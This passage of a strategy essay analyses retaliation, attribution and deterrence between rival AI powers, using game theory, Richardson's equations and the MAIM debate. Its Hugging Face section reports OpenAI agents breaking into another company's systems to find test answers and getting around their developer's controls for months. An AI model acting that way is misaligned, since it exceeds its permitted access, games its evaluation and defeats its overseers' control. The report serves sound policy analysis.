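The long-run result does not depend on the error rate, m, so a state that halves its error rate only postpones the decline. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the first misreading occurs after about 50 rounds on average, and at 10 per cent after about five. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

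### Forgiveness, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

Molander's remedy was to forgive some attacks unconditionally. A state that plays generous tit-for-tat answers restraint with restraint, but lets an apparent attack pass with probability f. Call the payoffs T = 5 for attacking a state that refrains, R = 3 for mutual restraint, P = 1 for mutual sabotage and S = 0 for being attacked while refraining. The most a state can safely forgive is

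f = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P))

The part before the comma is the highest f at which a rival gains nothing overall from a single attack. The attack gains it T − R = 2, but in the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − f and loses R − S = 3 if that happens. The expected loss, 3 × (1 − f), is at least 2 as long as f is at most 1/3. The part after the comma is the limit for a rival that attacks in every round. Such a rival would average 5f + (1 − f) per round, which exceeds R = 3 if f is above 1/2. The smaller limit applies, so the state can forgive one attack in three.

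Forgiving that often nearly removes the damage from noise. If both states play generous tit-for-tat with f = 1/3 and misread each other 1 per cent of the time, they refrain in about 98 per cent of moves and their average payoff is 2.98. Even at an error rate of 10 per cent, it is 2.84. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached a similar result in 1992 by simulating populations of competing strategies. Tit-for-tat first displaced constant attackers, and generous tit-for-tat then replaced it.

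The forgiveness has to be random so that a rival can't exploit it. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) discusses a more predictable rule, tit-for-two-tats, under which a state retaliates only after two attacks in a row. A rival that understood the rule could attack every other round without being punished, and average 4 points per round.

Contrition deals with a state's own errors. If A attacks by mistake, it accepts one retaliatory strike without answering it, and both then return to restraint. This works when a state knows it was at fault, for instance because a contractor sabotaged the rival without orders. It doesn't help in round 2 of the example, where A believes B attacked first. A could show contrition only if its engineers later traced the failed run to a faulty power supply.

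Under win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, a state repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. When two such states are at peace and one attacks by mistake, the attacker gets 5 and attacks again, while the victim gets 0 and switches to attacking. Both then get 1, both switch, and peace returns. The rule does badly against a constant attacker, because the victim switches back to restraint every second round and gets 0.

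*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared these remedies in tournaments and simulations. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. The noise consisted of random errors in carrying out a choice, so contrition may not work as well when the errors are in a state's intelligence about what its rival did.

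When Knight and colleagues added 1 per cent noise to the second tournament, tit-for-tat fell from 1st place to 28th out of 63, and average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent. The new winner, which had originally come 47th, cooperated slightly less than average. This is probably only limited evidence against generosity between two rival AI powers, because they mostly face each other, whereas a tournament winner can collect points from dozens of weak opponents. Most entrants had also not prepared for noise.

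A rival can also pass off deliberate attacks as errors. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two players using suitably generous strategies always return to mutual cooperation after an error, but notes that an apparent error may be a ploy. The 1/3 limit makes such ploys unprofitable, but only if the state knows the payoffs well enough to calculate the limit.

### When each reply is a little larger

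In the prisoner's dilemma every attack is the same size, so the game cannot show counter-escalation. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war, wrote down a pair of equations for arms races that can:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The variables x and y are the two states' levels of hostile activity, originally their spending on arms. The terms on the left are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other, and a and b measure how strongly cost and caution restrain each state. The terms g and h represent the grievances that would drive each state's hostility even if the other did nothing.

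The activity settles down if ab is greater than kl. To see why, suppose x rises by 1. That eventually raises y by l/b, which in turn raises x by kl/(ab). If this second rise in x is less than 1, each later rise is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies out, but if it is more than 1, the rises keep growing.

Set a, b, g and h all to 1. Then k and l can be read as the size of a reply relative to the blow, and anything above 1 is over-retaliation. Starting from no hostility at all, the two states behave as follows:

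| Time | Each replies at half strength (k = l = 0.5) | Each replies 20% too strongly (k = l = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

The results in the second column can occur even if neither state wants escalation. If each state overestimates the harm it suffers by a fifth and then retaliates with what it considers equal harm, k and l are both 1.2. Such overestimates are easy to imagine for attacks on AI, where the two sides have no common measure of damage. Exact copying is also unsafe, because when k and l are both 1, any lasting grievance makes hostility rise steadily without limit.

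If one state over-retaliates, the other can keep the exchange stable by holding back, but the conflict can still be very damaging. If A replies at 1.5 times the strength of B's attacks and B replies at half the strength of A's, kl is 0.75 and the exchange settles, but at levels of 10 for A and 6 for B instead of 2 each.

Slow reactions can destabilize even a stable pair. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) gives a formula for the longest delay at which a pair stays stable. With time measured in years, the half-strength pair in the table swings more and more widely if both states react more than about 12.5 months late. This version of the model also delays each state's own restraint. If a state could pull back at once and only its knowledge of its rival were late, the condition ab > kl would keep the pair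 stable at any delay. The result is therefore most worrying for covert operations that a government cannot quickly recall.

Richardson's equations cannot hold indefinitely in the explosive case, because states run out of missiles, targets or money. The equations also leave out what each side thinks the other wants.

### Restraint in the spiral and deterrence models

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis focused on intentions when he contrasted two explanations of how states blunder into war. In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival because it mistakenly believes the rival will then behave better. The rival becomes more frightened or angry and hits back, and the first state decides that its punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, a state mistakenly makes concessions. Its rival takes them as weakness and demands more, and may ignore the warning when the state finally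 decides to fight.

Restraint has opposite effects in these models. Suppose B corrupted A's training run because it feared that A was about to dominate it. If A doesn't retaliate, B has some evidence that A is less dangerous than B thought, and may stop. But if B wants to dominate A, it learns that sabotage works and goes unpunished, so it will probably attack again. Retaliation would confirm B's fears in the first case but might stop B in the second.

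MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of lecture notes on Jervis's argument, offers four tests for choosing between the two models. Concessions are riskier if the rival has large hidden aims, if its claims are illegitimate, if it is strong, and if the concessions would strengthen it for the next dispute. The rival's view of itself also matters, according to the notes, because an aggressor that believes it is the victim will see firmness as unprovoked hostility.

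The tests give conflicting results for two AI superpowers. The rival is strong, and a lead in AI probably helps a state extend that lead. Both points favour firmness. But under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival because it fears for its survival, and it would consider its own aims defensive. Firmness towards such a state would probably start a spiral, so this favours restraint.

Governments also misjudge how their actions look to others. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, observes that leaders usually think their own peaceful intentions are obvious and rarely try to see themselves as an adversary does. In 1907–08 Theodore Roosevelt exaggerated tensions with Japan so that Britain would restrain the Japanese, but the British concluded instead that Washington needed a warning. Jervis also suggests that a state with a reputation for firmness can avoid a confrontation without looking weak,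 although he concedes there is little evidence for this. If he is right, forgiveness is safest for a state that has recently shown it will fight.

Better understanding would not prevent every spiral. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes conflicts driven by misperception from "tragic" ones driven by real competition for security. If the first state to build a certain AI really could dominate the others, its rivals would have good reason to attack even if they understood its intentions perfectly.

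### Few rounds and a possible last one

The games in Axelrod's second tournament averaged 151 moves, and he did not tell the entrants how long each would last. Withholding the length mattered because a known last round undermines cooperation. If two states know that round 10 is the last, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both sabotage. Since they will do so whatever happens in round 9, neither gains by holding back in round 9 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Real players seldom reason that far ahead, but thinking even a few rounds ahead can make the last rounds dangerous.

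If neither state knows which round will be the last, deterrence depends on w, the chance that there will be another round. A state that attacks a tit-for-tat state once gains 2 points now and loses 3 points in the next round, if there is one. The threat of retaliation deters the attack only if 3w is at least 2, so w must be at least 2/3. Axelrod intended each move to have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being the last, which put w close to 1. Two states that expect one of them to win the AI race within a year or two might put w much lower.

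A state can also forgive less in a short race, because the race may end before it can carry out the retaliation that makes generosity safe. With w = 0.8, it can forgive at most one attack in six instead of one in three, and with w = 2/3 it cannot forgive any. But noise also has less time to do harm. Two states that misread each other 10 per cent of the time have a 35 per cent chance of getting through five rounds without an error, and the chance rises to 90 per cent if they misread each other 1 per cent of the time. In such a short game, the first mistake matters far more than the long-run average payoff of 2.25.

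The errors are unlikely to be symmetric, either. Covert sabotage is meant to look like an accident, so a victim will probably miss real attacks more often than it sees false ones. If each state misses 40 per cent of real attacks and sees an attack 5 per cent of the time when there was none, two tit-for-tat states would refrain from attacking in about 89 per cent of moves, because a missed attack goes unanswered, just as a forgiven one does. But 40 per cent is above the safe limit of a third, so each state could gain by attacking. A state in this position should improve its detection before it considers being generous.

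The stakes may matter most. If a decisive attack were worth 6 or more instead of 5, the prospect of retaliation in kind would not deter it, however many rounds remained. Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, lists two dangers when striking first gives a large advantage. One side may attack to seize the advantage, and the other because it fears being too late. A state that believes its rival's next training run will be decisive has both reasons to attack.

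It may be wrong about that. If a lead in AI turns out to be temporary, the two states will still have to trade and share borders or sea lanes, so the game will continue in other fields. A government that convinces its rival of this raises w, which makes retaliation a better deterrent.

The game also assumes equal players. A state with plenty of spare compute might still get 2.5 after being sabotaged, so retaliation in kind would lower its payoff by only 0.5 and could not cancel a gain of 2.

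### The exchanges between Iran, Israel and the United States

If both sides play strict tit-for-tat, one attack leads them to take turns retaliating indefinitely. In April 2024, however, Israel answered Iran's missiles and drones with a small strike, and Iran let that strike go unanswered, as a generous tit-for-tat player would.

Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer by political scientists, uses that small strike to show how the spiral and deterrence models disagree. Israel's allies were relieved, because a larger strike might have started a wider war. Hawkish ministers predicted that it would embolden Iran, and one of them called it "weak". Iran fired at Israel again in October, which fits the hawks' prediction. It fits a spiral equally well, because Israel had first killed several of Iran's allies and one of its generals.

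Iran's restraint after Israel's reply that October is better evidence for the deterrence model, since Israel launched a much heavier attack the following June. But Israel had other reasons for the timing: it feared Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran's defences were weak. A stronger reply from Iran might have delayed the attack or brought it forward.

Richardson's equations fit only parts of the record. The exchanges stopped after October 2024, whereas the equations predict that both sides' attacks will grow together if each reply is somewhat larger than the last blow. The violence then jumped when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and again when the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026. Neither attack was a reply to a recent Iranian strike. In the equations' terms, the pressure to attack came less from k, the reaction to the last blow, than from g, the standing fear of an Iranian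 bomb. Since the summer of 2026 the fighting has looked more like the stable case at a high level, with regular strikes that neither stop nor grow into full-scale war.

Tit-for-tat describes the shipping dispute better. In April 2026 Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the United States kept its blockade, and Iran resumed firing on ships. Both moves were public, so neither side had misread the other. Noise is a more likely factor in July, when Iran attacked merchant ships that it said had broken the June agreement, and the American blockade returned within a week. If the ships had kept to the terms, one mistaken judgement restarted the cycle.

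In the game, mutual sabotage ends fastest when both players refrain from attacking in the same round, as the two governments agreed to do in June. Two strict tit-for-tat players can do this only if both happen to fail to detect the other's attack in the same round. The governments did it by negotiation, but they had no agreed way to check an alleged breach before responding to it.

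## Retaliating against the wrong state

A two-player game cannot show what happens when the victim punishes a state that did nothing. After a training run fails, a government may have several suspects and may not be sure that anyone attacked it. It can mistake an accident for sabotage, blame the wrong state, or blame a government for something a private person or an AI system did.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives real examples of mistaken attribution. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee warned the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The party's own Michigan branch had hired the hackers to imitate a Russian attack.

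Blaming the wrong state is especially likely after a false flag, an attack that the culprit disguises as somebody else's. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the Pentagon discovered intruders in its networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* explains that investigators can often trace where an attack came from but find it much harder to tell whether the hackers were acting for their state.

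### How sure a victim can be

Suppose a large training run fails, and the government knows that about 5 per cent of such failures are sabotage. The engineers find warning signs, such as unexplained changes to the data. These signs appear in 80 per cent of sabotage cases and 10 per cent of accidents. It is easiest to see what follows by imagining 1,000 failed runs:

1. Sabotage caused 50 of the failures and accidents caused 950.
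2. The signs appear in 40 of the sabotage cases and 95 of the accidents, which makes 135 cases.
3. The chance that a run with the signs was sabotaged is therefore 40/135, or about 30 per cent.
4. If the chief suspect is responsible for 60 per cent of sabotage, it caused 24 of the 135 failures, or about 18 per cent.

A government that struck its chief suspect whenever it saw these signs would be right about 18 per cent of the time. In about 70 per cent of cases it would be retaliating for an accident, and in about 12 per cent it would be punishing the wrong suspect for real sabotage. If private hackers had carried out a third of the attacks it traced to the suspect, it would be right only 12 per cent of the time.

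Most of the alarms are false, even though the signs are eight times as common in sabotage as in accidents, because accidents are 19 times as common as sabotage.

Further evidence can help a little or a lot, depending on what it is about:

| What changes | Chance of sabotage | Chance that striking the chief suspect is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 18% |
| The signs appear in every case of sabotage | 34% | 21% |
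| The suspect is certainly the culprit if there was sabotage | 30% | 30% |
| Sabotage causes 20% of failures instead of 5% | 67% | 40% |
| Engineers find a second, independent sign that is just as telling | 77% | 46% |
| The signs appear in 1% of accidents instead of 10% | 81% | 48% |
| Engineers prove that somebody sabotaged the run | 100% | 60% |

Proof of sabotage makes the most difference to how confident a government can be that a rival is responsible. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that a training run was sabotaged rather than failing by accident, the chance that a particular rival sabotaged it cannot be higher than that, even if the government knows who would have done it. A government should therefore usually ask its engineers whether there was an attack before asking its intelligence agencies who carried it out. Some evidence shows both, such as an intercepted message in which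 the rival's officers discuss the attack.

The second sign counts in full only if it is independent of the first. Two alarms from the same faulty storage system should count as one. The share of failures caused by sabotage is also largely a guess, because there is no public record of sabotaged frontier training runs. Two advisers could therefore agree on all the forensic evidence and still disagree about whether to strike.

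### Why one suspicious state emboldens the others

Baliga and his co-authors ask how such doubts affect the attackers. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. An attacker knows how much it would gain, and it loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees an imperfect signal of what happened and works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty. It gains y by retaliating against the guilty state and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates if

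chance of guilt > 1 − y

If y is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure to justify a strike. If the defender is 18 per cent sure, a strike is justified only if the benefit of a correct strike is more than four and a half times the harm of a mistaken one.

Suppose a signal fits states A and B equally well, and the two attack equally often. Each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If A starts attacking three times as often as B, the chances become 75 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B. The defender then retaliates less against B, so B attacks more often too. Baliga and colleagues conclude that when one state becomes more aggressive, all the others do too, because their attacks are more likely to be blamed on that state.

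This complicates MAIM, under which states are meant to make their readiness to sabotage one another widely known. A state that announces it will sabotage any bid for dominance makes itself the chief suspect whenever a training run fails. A third state or a criminal group could then attack at less risk.

Better detection can make things worse. In one of the paper's invented examples, Israel or Saudi Arabia may attack Iran. At first Iran misses a third of the attacks by either state. One kind of warning usually means Israel attacked, and another can only mean Saudi Arabia did. Iran retaliates if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. This threat limits Israel to attacking at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia to 50 per cent.

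Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss look Saudi. Its deterrence collapses in four steps:

1. At the old rates of attack, a Saudi-looking warning now means Saudi Arabia only 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops retaliating after one.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity.
3. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so an Israeli-looking warning now means Israel only 62 per cent of the time, and Iran stops retaliating after those too.
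4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

In each round, Israel and Saudi Arabia each have a one-in-three chance of being able to attack. The overall chance of an attack rises from 43 to 67 per cent, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

Looking for certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, but can find it in only some of their attacks. When the snippet is missing, the investigators now doubt that North Korea was responsible, so the United States retaliates less often. In the paper's example, North Korea then attacks 33 per cent of the time, up from 25 per cent.

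In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and it was also one of the most useful changes in the training-run example. An AI project can do this mostly through routine work, such as keeping complete records of each run so that engineers can recognise an ordinary failure.

The same logic applies to false flags. An attacker that can imitate others tends to imitate a state that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A distinctive style makes a good disguise because defenders trust it as evidence of who attacked. The accused state can also exploit this to deny its own attacks. For example, China's reputation for hacking tempts others to work through Chinese computers, which makes it easier for China to deny the attacks it does carry out.

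In an AI race, a state could use a false flag attack to delay two rivals. If the third-placed state sabotaged the leader and framed the second-placed state, the leader might retaliate against the second-placed state and delay it as well.

The model probably makes mistaken retaliation look safer than it is, because the game ends once the defender retaliates. In reality, an innocent state that lost a data centre would hit back, believing that the other side had attacked first. In the model, giving the defender a milder weapon can also weaken deterrence, because the defender is tempted to use it whenever it is unsure who attacked. In the wargames, however, players with a quiet way to respond were less likely to choose a forceful one. A government that worries more about escalation than about the next attack should probably give more weight to the wargames.

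In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) advise retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't.

### Blame and inherited feuds

A victim that knows who attacked it may still be better off keeping quiet. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this as a "blame game", in which one player decides whether to attack and the other decides whether to blame the first publicly. Blame hurts some attackers but not others, and the victim may not know which kind it is facing. If it blames an attacker that blame cannot hurt, it shows everyone that it has no effective response.

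Suppose a victim gains 3 by blaming a vulnerable attacker and loses 2 by blaming an invulnerable one. It should then blame the attacker only if the attacker is more than 40 per cent likely to be vulnerable. Edwards and his co-authors find that tolerating an attack can be rational, even when the public strongly criticises the government for doing so. R&D World quotes one of them, Robert Axelrod, as saying that always blaming and retaliating is a mistake.

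Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky describe a different kind of misplaced blame in *Cycles of Conflict* (2014). In their model, two groups face each other over many generations. Each generation sees only an imperfect signal of what the other group did last, so it cannot tell which side started the fighting. Some groups are hostile by nature, but most would rather cooperate with a peaceful neighbour. One misread signal can therefore start a conflict that continues because each generation responds to the hostility of the one before.

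The conflict eventually ends because fighting stops being evidence that the other side is hostile. Suppose 10 per cent of groups are hostile by nature, and each round carries a 5 per cent chance of a mistake that starts a lasting conflict. If the other side attacks in the first round, there is a 69 per cent chance that it is hostile. After 60 rounds, a mistake would almost certainly have started a conflict anyway, so if the other side is fighting then, the chance that it is hostile is only about 10 per cent. Some generation then tries a peaceful act to see whether the other side responds peacefully. If it does, peace returns until the next mistake.

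Two AI powers could apply this reasoning when they have lost track of who began a series of attacks. But the groups in the model have many generations to discover their error, while a race between two states may end after only a few exchanges of attacks.

### Who attacked Hugging Face

The breach of the American company Hugging Face in July 2026 tested attribution under real conditions. The company hosts a large public collection of AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that can carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below.

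| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Detects an intrusion and fights it off | Does not notice that its agents are responsible |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about its models' behaviour but sees no link to Hugging Face |
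| 20 July | Says that it has already replaced some of the stolen access keys and that an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation | Finds the stolen keys, contacts Hugging Face and realises that the two incidents are probably the same |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

Nobody worked out who was responsible until nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had described an autonomous system that carried out many thousands of actions, but the company did not know which model powered it. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) notes that Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI learned who was responsible only when it asked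 Hugging Face to cancel keys that were no longer valid.

Suppose the victim had been China's national AI project instead. Its investigators would have seen a highly capable intruder with no obvious interest in money, which would suggest a state. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets rather than looking for anything a human attacker could sell. The investigators might then have found the name of a server belonging to a leading American developer, and on 17 July the same developer would have written to ask about the damage. Beijing could easily have read that as an attempt to learn how well the attack had worked.

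If Beijing had asked Washington for an explanation that day, American officials and OpenAI's managers would have sincerely denied any involvement, although OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble. A government's denial is weak evidence because a guilty government would also deny involvement, and after July 2026 even a denial that everyone believes to be honest is weaker evidence than it was before.

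China could therefore have traced the attack to the right country, company and even server, and still retaliated by mistake, because nobody had ordered the attack. Better tracing would not have prevented this, and neither would identifying the model, since anyone can download an open model and many people can rent a closed one. Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese open model, but that did not make China a party to the incident.

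The real case was easier than this imaginary one in several ways. The intruders stole data, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, so a government might have treated the breach as spying. Hugging Face was also an American company, and its chief executive publicly accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If a foreign government had been threatening to retaliate, Washington might have told OpenAI to say nothing. Vectra AI, a security company, argues in its blog post *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* that without OpenAI's admission there would have been little to identify the attacker.

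### What it costs to be sure

Waiting is the simplest remedy. Suppose a correct strike is worth 6 and a mistaken one is worth minus 10. A government that is 18 per cent sure it has identified the attacker expects to lose about 7 by striking. If an investigation makes it 90 per cent sure, it expects to gain 4.4. But if the rival is pulling ahead, a correct strike may lose value over time because it comes too late to restore the balance. If that value falls by 1 a month, the expected gain drops to 0.8 after four months and to zero after just under five.

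A slow investigation can therefore make retaliation pointless, but on these figures waiting is still better than striking at once. The government gives up a gain of at most 4.4 by waiting, whereas an immediate strike would leave it about 7 worse off. The case for waiting is weaker if the attacker can strike again in the meantime, so the victim should spend the first days closing off whatever route the attacker may have used.

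Sharing forensic evidence can save a lot of time. Hugging Face had spent days investigating without identifying the attacker, but the two American companies did so within a day of comparing their evidence. Rival states would be much more reluctant to compare evidence, because the victim's records would reveal details of its project. They could limit the exposure by exchanging fingerprints of stolen keys and suspicious files, which would show a match without revealing the originals. An innocent state might agree quickly, but a guilty one could stall for months while its own project moved ahead, so the victim would need to set a deadline at the outset.

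Outside investigators may help if neither side trusts the other, though someone has to decide what they can examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse its agents' breach of Hugging Face but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's agents had been getting around its controls since May. A suspect government could limit an international inquiry in the same way.

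Asking the rival over a hotline takes only a few hours, so in a close race it delays the victim less than any other remedy. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents that could serve this purpose. The victim could ask whether one of the rival's companies had lost control of a model, which is easier to admit than sabotage. But asking would also warn a guilty rival that the victim has noticed the attack, and give it time to hide evidence or prepare for a strike.

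A government's answer to a rival's question is useful only if the government can find out what its own developers are doing. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the American think tank IAPS, calls for standard rules on reporting incidents that involve models used inside a company, including who must be told and how soon. Such rules would help a government answer correctly, although on 17 July 2026 OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report.

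A government could also publish a standard of proof, such as a promise to retaliate only when its engineers have shown that there was sabotage and it is at least 90 per cent sure which government ordered it. Innocent states would have less to fear, and ministers under pressure at home would have a reason to wait. But an attacker could aim to leave just enough doubt that the standard isn't met, and the victim might have to reveal secret sources to show that it had met the standard.

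The promise would be hardest to keep late in a race. If the government were 85 per cent sure that the rival was responsible, and the rival were a month from finishing a decisive model, ministers would be tempted to strike anyway. A rival that expected this would not find the standard very reassuring.

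## Whether the fear of retaliation prevents the first attack

A rival that expects heavy retaliation may never attack at all. In most conflicts that would be good news, but it is awkward for MAIM, which needs states to believe that their rivals really will sabotage a bid for AI dominance. The problem has four steps:

1. MAIM deters a bid for dominance only if the bidding state believes that its rivals would sabotage the project.
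2. If that state would retaliate heavily, its rivals will be afraid to sabotage it, so it has little reason to believe their threats.
3. If it would retaliate weakly or not at all, sabotage is cheap, and its rivals will sabotage its ordinary projects too.
4. MAIM therefore leads either to empty threats or to constant sabotage.

### Looking for a reply of the right size

The conclusion follows only if no reply is both heavy enough to discourage casual sabotage and light enough to leave the threat believable. The inequality for an attack on a closed nuclear programme, p × r × V > C, can test this. For an AI project, p becomes the rival's estimate of the chance that the project is a bid for dominance. As before, r is the chance that an attack would stop it, V is the rival's loss if nobody stopped it, and C is the loss the rival expects from attacking, mostly through retaliation.

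If V = 100 and r = 0.4, sabotage is worth 40 against a project that is certainly a bid for dominance and 4 against a project with a 10 per cent chance of being one. Rivals who expect to lose 20 from retaliation will attack the first project and leave the second alone, as MAIM requires. Any expected loss between 4 and 40 would have the same effect.

This middle range disappears if rivals can't tell the two projects apart. If they estimate p at 0.3 for both, sabotaging either is worth 12 to them. They will attack neither if the harm from retaliation would be 20, and both if it would be 10. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. If so, the dilemma is close to correct in practice, even though retaliation of the right size is possible in principle.

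Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI found that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Such beliefs raise V, so a rival that holds them will accept much heavier retaliation.

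### The case that the victim's reply can stay small

The proponents' fullest defence is *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025). Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

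A change in norms might persuade third countries to stay out of the conflict, but it will calm the victim only if the victim agrees that its project was an act of aggression, something governments seldom accept. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, which they described in September 2025 as ongoing. The war that began five months later went far beyond sabotage, but the attackers' belief that they were removing a threat did not limit Iran's response.

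Hendrycks and Khoja also expect rivals to start with milder sabotage. Each step would show that the rivals were more alarmed and willing to go further, while leaving time for talks. If the two governments had not agreed on red lines, the victim would at least learn from an early attack that it had crossed one. If the victim hardened its project and refused every demand, it would confirm its hostile intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures.

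This works only for attacks that the victim recognises. The steps also cover only the saboteur's actions, and the victim will choose its own response and may escalate faster. To keep that response small, governments would have to accept in advance that some sabotage of their own projects does not justify serious retaliation. States already accept something similar for spying, which they routinely condemn but very rarely treat as a reason for war, so this may be more politically feasible than it sounds.

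Their third argument is that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation". In nuclear deterrence, a state has to be able to survive a first strike and hit back. Under MAIM, rivals disrupt a project because it threatens them, even if no one has attacked them. This is a good answer to critics who doubt that the saboteur could retaliate after an attack, but it doesn't address the worry that the state whose project is sabotaged will retaliate.

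Their strongest point may be that rivals would have reasons to attack a project that threatened to dominate them even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it saw no other way to stop the project. MAIM should therefore be compared with an unregulated race, not with peace. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that a race also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, but leaves open whether MAIM or a race is more dangerous.

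### Critics who expect the victim to hit back

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that the victim can deter sabotage. They read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. They suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its projects and hide their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

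Hendrycks and Khoja argue that American generals' hints at a nuclear response have deterred destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, even without a precise red line. If vague threats are that effective, however, they could also deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review referred to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" and did not name cyberattacks, so it is doubtful that a corrupted training run would qualify.

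The victim has much the same credibility problem as the saboteur, because a threat of massive retaliation is also hard to believe. Retaliating would not restore a ruined training run, and the victim would be risking its cities over a few months of lost work. The United States announced a policy of massive retaliation in 1954, and critics soon objected that Moscow would not believe the United States would carry it out over a small attack.

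Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, puts rough probabilities on each step of the argument for MAIM, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
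| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its proponents predict. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. This wouldn't necessarily mean war, since the United States might instead keep building in hardened or scattered data centres. But MAIM relies on the United States backing down after serious sabotage, and these estimates give a 40 per cent chance that it would not.

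Delaney thinks the victim's response would depend partly on what the saboteur did with its own project. If China kept racing while it sabotaged American AI, the United States would probably escalate. If China offered to slow down too, the United States would find it easier to accept a settlement. It could even tell the public that it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns, which would help it avoid being seen as giving in.

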